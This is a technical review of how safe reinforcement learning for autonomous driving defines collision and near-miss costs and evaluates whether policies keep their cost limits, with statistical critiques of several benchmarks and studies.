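| What happens | Every time step, drive continues | Every event, drive continues | First event only, drive ends |
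|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping a barrier for 12 steps | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| One violent impact, in contact for 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knocking over three cones, 1 step each | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaving the road and staying off it for 50 steps | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Counting time steps is useful because an agent that has already touched the barrier still gains by steering away from it. But the total measures how long contact lasts, which is a poor guide to how bad the collision was. The total also depends on the length of the simulator's time step. If each step were half as long, the same scrape would have a cost of 24, while the violent impact might still have a cost of 1.

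Li and colleagues describe their cost rule in two ways. In their general settings, they specify a cost of 1 for each time step of collision, but in describing the safe-driving task, they say only that the simulator records the crash with a cost of 1. Someone who rebuilt the task from the second description could count each crash only once, which would give much lower costs for the same driving.

Episode costs counted by time step are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues' agent reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average episode cost of 2.2. That average could come from two brief knocks in every drive or from a single 22-step scrape in one drive. Either way, at least one successful drive included a collision or time off the road. An agent trained with a fixed penalty averaged 14.1, which is clearly worse but just as ambiguous.

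Cost totals from different tasks are even less comparable. Huang and colleagues also used a simple racing game that adds a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids. An agent that ignored this cost averaged 580 per episode.

Speeding makes costs in the offline MetaDrive data harder to interpret, because a car can speed for a long time without touching anything. Liu and colleagues list maximum episode costs of 85 for their easy and hard tasks and 50 for the medium ones, in drives of up to 1,000 steps. They don't state how much each violation adds to the cost. If it were 1 per step, a drive with a cost of 85 could have included 85 steps of speeding on an empty road, or a long slide along a barrier.

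### What ending the drive does

If a crash ends the drive, the agent can crash only once per episode, so the average episode cost is easy to interpret. In the scenarios of Schmidt and colleagues, it is the crash rate, ignoring the discount. In SMARTS, it is ten times the share of drives that end in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of the road, plus any cost for leaving the route. The average cost in MetaDrive's safe-driving task can't be converted into a share of drives in this way.

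Ending the drive also takes away the reward that the agent would have earned later. In SMARTS, the agent earns 1 point per metre travelled and 30 points for reaching the goal. Consider a route of 200 metres, worth 230 points in all:

- A crash after 80 metres leaves the agent with 80 points, so it forfeits 150.
- A crash after 190 metres leaves it with 190 points, so it forfeits only 40.

The reward contains no crash penalty, but an agent trained on the reward alone would still have a reason to avoid crashing, because it would lose the reward for the rest of the route. This loss is largest at the start of the route and shrinks towards the goal, although a crash near the goal is no less dangerous.

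The effect can reverse if the agent expects to lose points for the rest of the drive. Leng and colleagues report that the four comparison methods in their left-turn task had negative average returns, and suggest that these agents drove fast to avoid accumulating more negative rewards. A crash that ended such a drive would also stop the losses, so the −50 collision penalty would deter the agent only if it outweighed that benefit.

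A similar problem may exist in SMARTS, where leaving the route doesn't end the drive. Li, Kooij and Spaan don't say whether the cost of 10 for leaving the route applies once or at every step. If it applied at every step, ten seconds off the route would take 40 steps and add 400 to the total cost. A crash would add 10 and prevent any further costs, so an agent that had left the route could lower its total cost by crashing.

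Li, Kooij and Spaan tried several other designs before this one, and they describe in an appendix what went wrong with each. In one, they let the drive continue after an unsafe event, as in the MetaDrive task of Huang and colleagues. At the intersection and the T-junction, a car that left the road early in training could stay off it until time ran out. These useless steps filled up the store of past experience that the agent learns from, and severely hindered its learning.

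This is a good reason to end the drive at a junction, but a weaker one on MetaDrive's obstacle courses. A car that clips a cone there is usually still on the road, so the agent can learn from the next stretch. If every touched cone ended the drive, an untrained agent would rarely reach the later part of the map.

### A crash counted twice

Schmidt and colleagues include crashes in both the cost and the reward because they wanted to compare their constrained agent with ordinary agents, which ignore the cost. Without the reward of −100 for a crash, ordinary agents would have no explicit penalty to learn from. With it, even they can find policies that meet the constraint.

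Counting a crash in both the reward and the cost makes the comparison between agents less informative. An agent trained on the reward alone loses 100 points in a crash. The constrained agent loses the same 100 points plus the multiplier times the cost, and its multiplier starts at 100. At the start of training, a crash therefore counts for about 200 points. If the constrained agent then crashes less often, the reason may be the separate treatment of cost, or a penalty twice as large may have been enough. Telling these apart would require also training the reward-only agent with a penalty of 200, and preferably with several other values.

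Double counting can also hide the fact that a constraint has no effect. If the −100 penalty alone keeps crashes below the limit, a multiplier that adapts freely can fall to zero, and the agent passes the test without help from the constraint. The return also becomes harder to interpret, since a low value may come from slow driving or from a few crashes at −100 each.

Two arrangements are cleaner. Li, Kooij and Spaan leave crashes out of the reward, which works because every method in their driving comparison uses the cost. In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues give ordinary agents the negative cost as an extra reward, so ordinary and safe RL agents learn from the same collision costs and differ mainly in how they weigh them.

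### Different costs for different events

Li, Kooij and Spaan also tried assigning a higher cost to collisions than to running off the road, but their agents drove off the road to incur the lower cost instead of learning to avoid collisions. The problem was worst where avoiding a collision took a series of well-timed actions, because the limits on acceleration and steering meant the car couldn't escape at the last moment.

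Suppose a collision has a cost of 10 and leaving the road has a cost of 2, and ignore the reward. If the agent stays on the road with a collision probability p, its expected cost is 10p. If it leaves the road, its cost is always 2. Leaving therefore has the lower expected cost whenever p is above 0.2. An untrained agent will often face a higher risk than that, so it learns to leave the road and gets little practice at avoiding other cars while staying on it. If both events had a cost of 10, leaving the road would never have the lower expected cost.

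Equal costs help the agent learn, but they remove a distinction that matters in a real emergency. When a collision is certain, an agent that incurs a cost of 10 either way has no reason to steer onto the grass rather than into an oncoming lorry, though a human driver should choose the grass.

Another option is to count each kind of event separately. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving at intersections with pedestrians and cyclists, uses several costs, each with its own limit and multiplier, so an agent can't offset too many trips off the road with fewer collisions. But separate limits can conflict. In one example from the paper, a cyclist cuts in ahead while another car tailgates the ego vehicle, and braking hard protects the cyclist but risks a collision from behind. When Lian and colleagues trained a standard Lagrangian agent, the policy changes that would reduce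 one cost often worked against those that would reduce another, so the corrections partly cancelled out.

### Time to collision

Near-miss costs penalize the agent before a collision occurs. The best-known measure is time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. It gives the time until contact if both vehicles keep their present speed and path. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s and the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 seconds. If the gap isn't closing, there is no predicted collision and the measure has no finite value.

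Teng and colleagues use the inverse of the time to collision, so before weighting, 4 seconds gives 0.25 and 1 second gives 1. They add the values for the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind. The rear value would penalise the careless cut-in from the section on simulated traffic, where the ego vehicle was travelling at 10 m/s ahead of a follower at 15 m/s. With a 5-metre gap, the time to collision is 1 second, and the ego vehicle incurs a cost even if the follower brakes in time.

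Other near-miss costs use different quantities. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. Its cost is

cost = max(0, 1 − gap / (T × speed))

where T is the shortest headway that counts as safe. In highway-merging experiments, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses plain distance and registers a violation when any vehicle comes closer than a safety margin.

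These measures often differ on which situations count as dangerous. The table compares all three measures in four scenes without a crash, with T set to 2 seconds and the safety margin to 10 metres for illustration.

| Scene | Inverse time to collision | Headway cost | Inside the 10-metre margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating: both cars at 20 m/s, 12 metres apart | 0 | 0.70 | No |
| Catching up: 20 m/s against 10 m/s, 60 metres apart | 0.17 | 0 | No |
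| Catching up: 15 m/s against 10 m/s, 20 metres apart | 0.25 | 0.33 | No |
| Creeping in a queue: both cars at 2 m/s, 5 metres apart | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A cost based on time to collision does not penalise tailgating, because the gap stays constant until the car ahead brakes. A cost based on headway penalises tailgating, but not a car that is closing fast from 60 metres away. A cost based on a fixed distance penalises neither of these, but does penalise cars in a harmless queue.

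None of these three measures suits the left turn well, since an oncoming car is neither ahead in the same lane nor behind. Leng and colleagues instead predict the positions of all the cars and check whether their outlines overlap, after enlarging each outline by 20 to 50 per cent to allow for error. They assume that other cars keep their speed and rate of turn, so a car that is about to give way can add a cost for a collision that would not have happened. They also divide the total cost by the number of surrounding vehicles. One dangerous car among ten therefore adds a tenth of the cost it would add on an otherwise empty road, which is hard to justify as a measure of danger.

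### Should near misses count as a cost?

One reason to count near misses as a cost is that crashes are rare. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* uses distance because collisions seldom occur in short simulations, while close approaches occur often enough to reveal a change in behaviour. A signal at every close approach also gives the agent more to learn from. In robot navigation tasks where costs were rare, Li, Kooij and Spaan found that agents underestimated their future cost early in training and exceeded the cost limit as a result. They regarded this as the main bottleneck in such tasks.

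Li, Kooij and Spaan tested two near-miss costs in driving trials. One used time to collision and the other used a risk field, which assigns a level of danger to the space around each vehicle. Both sped up learning at first, but the finished agents performed worse than those trained with a simple cost of 10 for a collision. The researchers suggest that near-miss measures cover only certain kinds of potential collision and so discourage the agent from exploring other solutions, while a cost for the collision alone leaves it free to find its own way to avoid a crash.

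This evidence is useful but not strong. Li, Kooij and Spaan give no figures for any of these trials, and even in their main driving comparison they trained each method only once. A different weight on the near-miss term might have changed the result. If a collision and the inverse time to collision had equal weights, four time steps spent 4 seconds from contact would add as much cost as a crash, so an agent could reduce its total cost by colliding quickly instead of making a long approach.

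Near-miss costs can also make an agent too cautious, since heavy traffic involves small gaps even when everyone drives well. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* guards against this by setting a lower limit on its cost. The cost comes from a safety index that rises as another vehicle gets closer or approaches faster. The agent incurs a cost when the index stays too high after an action, while a safe step can have a small negative cost, but never below −0.1. Without that limit, an agent could reduce its cost indefinitely by keeping far away from everyone. Even with the limit, ten safe steps at −0.1 could cancel one dangerous step with a cost of 1 in a simple sum over a drive.

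The strongest objection to near-miss costs is that a limit on them is hard to interpret. When only crashes count as a cost and each drive ends at its first crash, a limit on the average cost is a limit on the share of drives with a crash. A limit on summed inverse times to collision doesn't correspond to a crash rate, and benchmarks with different weights or thresholds can't use the same limit. Near-miss costs therefore seem better suited to training than to the final test, which should at least count actual collisions separately.

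### Impact speed, injury and fault

None of the collision costs in the first table depends on impact speed. A car that hits a wall at 15 m/s has nine times the kinetic energy of the same car at 5 m/s, but both crashes incur the same cost. The offline MetaDrive data include a cost for speeding, but it is counted separately from collisions.

Leng and colleagues come closest to measuring impact speed, because they multiply the cost of a predicted collision by the ego vehicle's current speed. But the two speeds can differ. A car that gently touches another while both drive at 15 m/s gets a high cost, while a car that has stopped in the path of oncoming traffic gets none because its own speed is zero.

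The costs in the table also don't account for injury. In MetaDrive's safe-driving task, one step of contact with a traffic cone adds the same cost as one step of contact with an occupied car. An agent could therefore hit more cars and still lower its episode cost by hitting fewer cones.

The benchmarks also assign costs without regard to fault. If another car hits the ego vehicle from behind, the ego vehicle incurs the same cost as if it had caused the crash. In the SMARTS overtaking scenario, where other cars change lane instantaneously, the agent can incur a cost of 10 for a collision that no driver could have prevented. Teng and colleagues point out that the vehicle exposed to a collision risk may not be its source. During training, they compare the risk that follows from a car's action with the risk under a safe reference policy, and hold the car responsible only for the excess. Their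 cost function does not make this distinction, so a car that merges correctly still incurs a cost when another vehicle approaches too fast from behind.

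## How a policy is judged to have kept within its cost limit

A cost function gives every drive a number. To decide whether a policy is safe, researchers then have to turn the numbers from many drives, and usually from several training runs, into one verdict. An influential protocol comes from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of robot tasks. Ray and colleagues take three measurements:

- the average return per episode of the final policy
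- the average episode cost of the final policy, which must not exceed the limit d
- the cost rate, which is all the cost from the whole of training divided by the number of time steps

The cost rate measures how much harm the agent did while learning. In Safety Gym, the cost limit d is 25 and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that just meets the limit on average throughout training has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Ray and colleagues admit that a very long run can have a low cost rate despite a dangerous start, and that a run whose episode costs swing between 0 and 50 can have the same cost rate as one that stays at 25.

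The ranking places any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. Across all 18 tasks, a Lagrangian agent earned 24 per cent of the return of an unconstrained agent, which ignored costs, while constrained policy optimisation earned 78 per cent. The Lagrangian agent still ranked higher than constrained policy optimisation because its average excess over the limit was 3 per cent of the unconstrained agent's, compared with 59 per cent for constrained policy optimisation.

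Taken literally, this rule would rank an average cost of 24.9 above one of 25.1, although three training runs are too few to detect such a small difference. Ray and colleagues therefore accept a policy whose excess cost is zero "within noise".

### Ten drives and six summaries

A policy's average cost can be within the limit even when some of its drives go far over it. In the ten invented drives below, the limit is 25, each time step in contact with something or off the road adds 1 to the cost, and the drive continues after a crash.

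| Drive | What happens | Episode cost | Reaches its destination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Nothing unsafe | 0 each | Yes |
| 5 | Waits behind a broken-down car until time runs out | 0 | No |
| 6 | Touches a cone for 1 step | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | Touches a cone for 2 steps | 2 | Yes |
| 8 | Cuts a corner and spends 30 steps off the road | 30 | Yes |
| 9 | Scrapes along a barrier for 103 steps | 103 | No |
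| 10 | Pushes against a parked lorry for 105 steps | 105 | No |

One usual summary of these drives is the catastrophe rate, the share of drives whose cost exceeds four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this measure in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 241/10 | 24.1 |
| Normalised cost | 24.1/25 | 0.96 |
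| Crash rate | Drives 6, 7, 9 and 10 | 40% |
| Violation rate (cost above 25) | Drives 8, 9 and 10 | 30% |
| Catastrophe rate (cost above 100) | Drives 9 and 10 | 20% |
| Success rate | Drives 1 to 4 and 6 to 8 | 70% |

The policy stayed within its cost limit by the first two measures. But if each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car scraped a barrier for more than ten seconds in one drive and pushed a lorry for more than ten seconds in another.

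A policy whose average cost is within the limit d can still have catastrophic drives, but fewer than 25 per cent of its drives can cost more than 4d. Costs are never negative, so if a quarter of drives cost more than 4d, those drives alone would push the average above d. A cap of 25 per cent is a very weak guarantee for a car.

Violation and catastrophe rates also depend on the limit. If the limit in the example were 35 and the driving were unchanged, drive 8 would no longer be a violation, and drives 9 and 10 would no longer be catastrophes because the threshold would rise to 140. The crash rate doesn't depend on the limit, but it counts touching a cone the same as ramming a lorry.

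Another measure averages only the worst drives. The worst tenth of this set is drive 10, with a cost of 105. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies this measure to five standard methods that constrain only the mean cost, and reports violations in the worst tenth on three navigation tasks. Each policy had 100 test episodes, so its figure depends on only ten.

### How long a violation lasts

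The 103 cost steps in drive 9 came in one unbroken stretch, but every figure in the summary table would be the same if they had come from 103 separate touches. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, a measure of safety during training that distinguishes the two cases. In their example, two simulated paths past a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but one stays inside for up to 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. They consider the longer stay more harmful and less useful for learning where the boundary lies.

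The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide training into thirds and pick one of them.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode. In a 50-step episode, 8 steps give 0.16 and 3 steps give 0.06.
3. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
4. Keep only the worst batches, for instance the worst 10 per cent.
5. Average the values that remain.

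In one task with a cost limit of 5, a Lagrangian method that reuses old experience finished with an average cost of 3.3, while another that learns only from fresh experience finished at 9.4. But the first method did worse on the new measure in the middle third of training. In its worst batches, it spent an average of 63 per cent of an episode in a single unbroken violation, compared with 22 per cent for the second method. These figures are averages over only three training runs.

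The measure is less suited to driving benchmarks where the first crash ends the drive, because a crash there can never last more than one step. Dividing by episode length also makes scores harder to compare when lengths vary. A 100-step scrape scores 0.33 in a 300-step drive, but only 0.10 if the car then stays stuck until a 1,000-step time limit.

### Averaging over several limits

A useful method should respond to whatever limit the designer chooses. Liu and colleagues therefore train each method in their offline benchmark under three different limits. They divide the cost under each limit by that limit, average the results, and count the method as safe if the average is below 1. Suppose that a method gives these costs:

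| Cost limit | Measured cost | Normalised cost | Limit kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 | No |
| 20 | 16 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 40 | 20 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Average | – | 0.9 | Counts as safe |

The method exceeds the strictest limit by 40 per cent but still passes, because its costs under the two looser limits are low enough to offset the excess. The average also hides the fact that the cost rises only from 14 to 20 when the limit quadruples from 10 to 40. Someone who needed a cost below 10 could not tell from the average of 0.9 whether the method could achieve it.

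The best remedy is to report the result for each limit separately. If a single figure is necessary, it should be the average excess over the limits, with any cost below its limit counted as zero excess. Here the excesses are 0.4, 0 and 0, which average 0.13. Any average above zero means that at least one limit was broken. Ray and colleagues average over tasks this way, so a very low cost on one task can't cancel a violation on another.

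### Why a parked car passes

The easiest way for a policy to keep within its cost limit is to leave the car stationary. Drive 5 in the invented set has a perfect safety record but is useless as a drive. Cost therefore has to be reported with the success rate, or at least with the return.

In Liu and colleagues' results on MetaDrive, a method called CPQ had an average normalised cost of 0.05, far below its limits. Its normalised reward was −0.06, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return on record for the task and 1 is the highest. They mark CPQ as safe, but they give their top rating on each task to the safe method with the highest reward, so a policy with such a low reward doesn't receive it.

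Tetteh and Fleming had the same problem on a simulated racing track with 200 barriers. In 1,000 test drives with six methods, no car completed the first of the track's seven stages. The methods' average costs correlated strongly with the distance their cars covered (0.98), mostly because two methods drove farther and hit more. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5. Still, a low cost is poor evidence of safe driving when no car completes a stage.

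Success rate and cost can also mislead when averaged separately, since the successful drives may be the ones with the crashes. A combined rate avoids this by counting only the drives that meet both conditions. In the invented set, seven of ten drives reach the destination, six of those seven stay within the cost limit, and four of those six incur no cost.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a policy completes 100 test drives without a crash. Its measured crash rate is zero, but its true rate over all the traffic the simulator could produce may well be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean drives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

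(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for all but the smallest tests.

| Clean drives | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Showing that a policy crashes in at most 1 in 1,000 drives takes about 3,000 drives without a crash, or about 4,700 if one crash occurs. Crashes are far rarer on real roads, so showing that a policy matches real-world rates would take many more drives.

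Tests are often much smaller. Liu and colleagues use 20 episodes, and a policy that drove all 20 without a crash could still have a true crash rate of almost 14 per cent. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each policy on 1,000 episodes, which would lower this upper bound to 0.3 per cent if there were no crashes.

Even then, the bound holds only if the test drives are independent and come from the same mix of roads and traffic as the drives the claim covers, and if the researchers settled on the policy before the test.

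### Few training runs

A clean test describes only one trained policy, but a claim about a training method also covers the policies it would produce with other seeds, so the sample size is the number of training runs. If three out of three runs produce a safe policy, the same formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the share of runs that would fail. Thousands of extra test drives for those three policies wouldn't lower that bound. With ten safe policies from ten runs, the bound is 26 per cent.

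Measured scores also vary a lot between runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, gives results for 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about plus or minus 90 per cent of the average score. It narrows to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, though, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with all 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores.

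The interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, is a standard way to make such comparisons more stable. It works for returns, but for costs it could discard the runs that went wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the interquartile mean as a general tool and recommends also reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks.

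### Choosing a checkpoint after the test

During training, the software regularly saves copies of the policy, known as checkpoints. If researchers test all of them and publish the best result, that result is partly luck. Suppose a training run produces 50 checkpoints, each with a true crash rate of 20 per cent. Each has a 1.2 per cent chance of completing 20 test drives without a crash. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 44 per cent. The formula would then wrongly put that checkpoint's crash rate below 14 per cent.

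A second test solves this. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses short tests of ten episodes only to select one checkpoint per seed. Each selected checkpoint then drives 1,000 episodes. The published results come from these episodes, 10,000 per method across ten seeds, and include the share of safe episodes and the largest single violation.

### Testing on the training maps

An agent can learn particular layouts, so a clean record on its training maps is evidence only about those maps. Repeating the test on the same maps doesn't help much, because 3,000 clean drives on 50 maps cover 3,000 traffic situations but only 50 road layouts.

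Training and test maps can also overlap by accident. Tetteh and Fleming trained their MetaDrive agents on a pool of 10,000 scenarios and requested test seeds 10,000 to 10,049, which look like new scenarios. However, the test procedure divides each seed by the size of the pool and uses the remainder as the scenario number, so the agents were tested on scenarios 0 to 49, all of which are in the training pool.

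The scenarios used in training were not recorded, so it is unknown how many of the 50 test scenarios each agent had already driven. Training lasted one million steps and no drive could exceed 1,000 steps, so each agent completed at least about 1,000 drives. If the simulator picked scenarios at random, a rough lower estimate is that a tenth of the test scenarios had come up before. If drives averaged 200 steps, the share would be about four tenths. Traffic varied at random during training, so an agent that had already driven a test map had done so with different traffic.

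### Vision-language signals on MetaDrive

Tetteh and Fleming disclose this overlap, and their study shows how hard it is to establish a safety improvement even with careful testing. A collision cost arrives only when the car hits something, so they tried to get an earlier warning from CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a sentence.

Every fourth step during training, CLIP compared an overhead picture of the scene with four sentences about good driving and four about danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". A good match with the first group added a small bonus to the reward. The average danger score was used to update the Lagrange multiplier. The policy did not receive the pictures as input. For comparison, Tetteh and Fleming trained a standard Lagrangian agent without these signals. Both agents had a cost limit of 25.

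| Setting | Traffic density | Map blocks | Training runs per method | Test drives per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 150 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 250 |
| Hard | 0.35 | 7 | 10 | 500 |

Each final policy drove 50 test episodes, which did not end if the car crashed or left the road. MetaDrive can change the traffic even when the scenario stays the same, and it carries over some state between episodes unless it is restarted. Tetteh and Fleming therefore fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every test episode.

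In the results below, the first number in each pair is for the standard agent and the second is for the agent with CLIP signals. The last column gives the 95 per cent interval for the change in catastrophe rate, in percentage points.

| Setting | Catastrophe rate | Violation rate | Mean episode cost | Mean return | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% → 32.7% | 18.0% → 38.7% | 81 → 195 | −307 → −845 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
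| Medium | 26.0% → 28.0% | 32.8% → 36.0% | 176 → 130 | −794 → −543 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 31.6% → 19.4% | 39.2% → 26.0% | 150 → 105 | −653 → −468 | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The signals seem to help on Hard and hurt on Easy. On Medium, the mean cost fell by a quarter but the catastrophe rate rose slightly, so whether they helped depends on the measure.

Every mean cost in the table is at least three times the limit of 25, so both methods fail under the Safety Gym rule in all three settings. Only one of the 36 trained policies averaged below the limit. It was a standard agent on Medium with a mean cost of 17, and it still had catastrophes in 6 per cent of its drives.

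The agents would have seemed far closer to the limit if judged by their costs at the end of training, which were 41 for the standard agent and 44 for the other on Hard. During training, the agents chose actions partly at random and the traffic varied, while in the test they always took the action they rated best and the traffic was fixed.

### How solid is the improvement on Hard?

The intervals in the table are calculated with each training run as one observation, which makes them much wider than if each drive counted separately. Among the standard agents on Hard, the catastrophe rate ranged from 14 to 60 per cent between runs. The margin of error on their average of 31.6 per cent is about 8 points based on the ten runs, but would be about 4 if all 500 drives were treated as independent.

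A permutation test shows that, with only three runs per method, even the interval for Easy is doubtful. The test divides the results of all the runs into two groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. On Easy, the standard agents had catastrophe rates of 20, 12 and 10 per cent, and the agents with CLIP signals had rates of 28, 50 and 20 per cent. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these give a gap as large as the observed one in the same direction, because two runs tie at 20 per cent. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, and with three runs per group it could never be lower than 1/20 = 0.05.

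Tetteh and Fleming applied such tests to their racing experiments, again with three runs per group. A version with a confidence gate, which shrinks the bonus when CLIP doesn't clearly distinguish good driving from bad, had an average cost of 30.5, against 40.2 without the gate. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Removing the danger score from the multiplier update raised the average cost only from 40.2 to 40.7 (p = 0.50).

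The evidence from Hard is stronger because each method has ten runs. When the runs are paired by seed, the agent with CLIP signals had the lower catastrophe rate in nine of ten pairs. If the signals made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The agent had the lower mean cost in only seven pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

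An accidental replication gives more reason for caution. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents to test a different adjustment of the gate, but the adjustment never took effect on MetaDrive, so these were five more runs per setting of the same method. On Hard, they had a catastrophe rate of 27.6 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent in the main set. Pooling all 15 runs gives a rate of 22.1 per cent and reduces the improvement over the standard agent from 12.2 percentage points to 9.5.

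The test procedure mattered too. An earlier evaluation used 20 drives per policy, a reused simulator, random traffic and a pool of only 100 scenarios. There, the large improvement was on Medium, where the catastrophe rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent, while on Hard it fell only from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent. Some of the policies also differed, so the procedure may not explain the whole reversal.

### Did the agent drive better or just drive less?

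Part of the gain on Hard may come from drives in which the car hardly moved. The agent with CLIP signals had no cost and a return below 20 in 28.6 per cent of its drives, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard agent. Without these drives, the catastrophe rate is about 27 per cent for the agent with CLIP signals and 33 per cent for the standard agent, so the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6.

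The better average return doesn't answer this objection, because returns on Hard averaged −653 and −468, and a car that stood still and scored about 0 would beat both. A success rate would help settle this, but Tetteh and Fleming report their MetaDrive results as return, cost and the two rates.

On the racing track, CLIP's scores were no higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times, so there was no sign of the early warning that motivated the method. This check was not run on MetaDrive. The danger score also had almost no effect on the multiplier, partly because its weight was tiny and partly because averaging over whole episodes removes the timing of any warning.

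The main remaining difference between the two agents is the reward bonus. In sampled drives on Hard, the gate typically let through 90 per cent or more of the bonus, so the agent collected a little extra at almost every step, up to about 62 points in a drive of 1,000 steps. Reaching the destination ends the drive, so a car can collect more of the bonus by dawdling until time runs out. This could explain the motionless cars, though the study didn't test the bonus on its own.

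## Results of agents trained in the simulated scenarios

Schmidt and colleagues ran the same methods on all six of their manoeuvres, so their 2022 results can be compared across both manoeuvres and methods. Their own method, SafeDQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the reward the agent can expect after each available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

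### Separate estimates of reward and risk

SafeDQN trains two such networks. One estimates future reward, Q, and the other estimates future cost, Q_C. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q − λQ_C

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. (The paper prints a plus sign here, but with a positive λ that would make the agent prefer risky actions.)

A DQN learns from a store of old experience. If a single network learned the penalised reward r − λc, its estimates would be out of date every time λ changed. With separate networks for reward (Q) and cost (Q_C), a new λ changes only how the agent combines their estimates. A person can also see why the agent rejected an action, because a high Q_C means danger and a low Q means little progress.

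The drawback is that the two networks' estimates rest on different assumptions about what the agent will do next. The reward estimates assume that it will always take the most rewarding action from then on, and the cost estimates assume that it will always take the safest one. Entering a short gap can therefore look both rewarding and safe, because one estimate assumes that the car will keep going and the other that it will brake as soon as there is danger, although it cannot do both. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a variant in which both estimates assume that the agent will follow the combined score.

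### Scores in six scenarios

SafeDQN was compared with plain DQN, PPO and RCPO+. In plain DQN and PPO, crashes affect training only through the reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from drives newly collected with the current policy and keeps each change to the policy small. RCPO+ adds a Lagrange multiplier and a separate cost estimate to PPO. Each method had four training runs per scenario, each lasting two million steps. The table gives the average return and the crash rate.

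| Scenario | DQN | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78, 0% | 141, 8% | 149, 4% | 150, 0% |
| Right turn | 74, 30% | 111, 10% | 71, 4% | 156, 0% |
| Roundabout | 42, 4% | 118, 18% | 66, 6% | 44, 0% |
| Highway-Drive | 14, 20% | 144, 20% | 153, 16% | 107, 18% |
| Highway-Merge | 4, 0% | 45, 2% | 21, 0% | 5, 0% |
| Highway-Split | 40, 0% | 148, 6% | 66, 0% | 132, 0% |

SafeDQN had no crashes in five scenarios. Its crash rate was much lower than every other method's in only two of them, the right turn and the roundabout. In the other three, at least one other method also had no crashes, although Schmidt and colleagues write that SafeDQN was much safer than all the other methods in all five.

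The variant did better at the roundabout, with a return of 97 and no crashes, but on Highway-Drive it crashed in 38 per cent of drives.

### How many cars arrived

Schmidt and colleagues don't report success rates, but the returns limit what those rates could be. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a crash or a wrong turn. At each step, it also earns points equal to its speed divided by the maximum speed. The total speed points from a drive depend only on the distance covered, so a slow trip earns as many as a fast one of the same length.

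SafeDQN averaged 44 points at the roundabout without crashing. If the published returns are undiscounted, as is usual, the share of cars that reached the goal was at most 44 percentage points larger than the share that took a wrong turn. That means at most 72 per cent of cars reached the goal, or 44 per cent if none took a wrong turn. On the merge, where the return was 5, the same reasoning gives at most 52 per cent, or 5 per cent without wrong turns. SafeDQN's crash-free record in these two scenarios is therefore partly due to cars that never reached the goal.

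The left-turn result is much stronger. The variant scored 158 there with almost no difference between runs, so a completed turn is probably worth about 158 points. If so, SafeDQN's score of 150 means that at most about 8 per cent of its drives failed. PPO's 141 is roughly what it would score if it completed every turn in which it didn't crash.

### How fair the comparison was

Schmidt and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training, with 100 drives per test. For each run, they discarded every test with a crash rate above the run's 10th percentile, then reported the highest return among the rest along with its crash rate. They chose the maximum because methods like DQN often get worse late in training, but selecting tests this way makes the reported crash rates too low.

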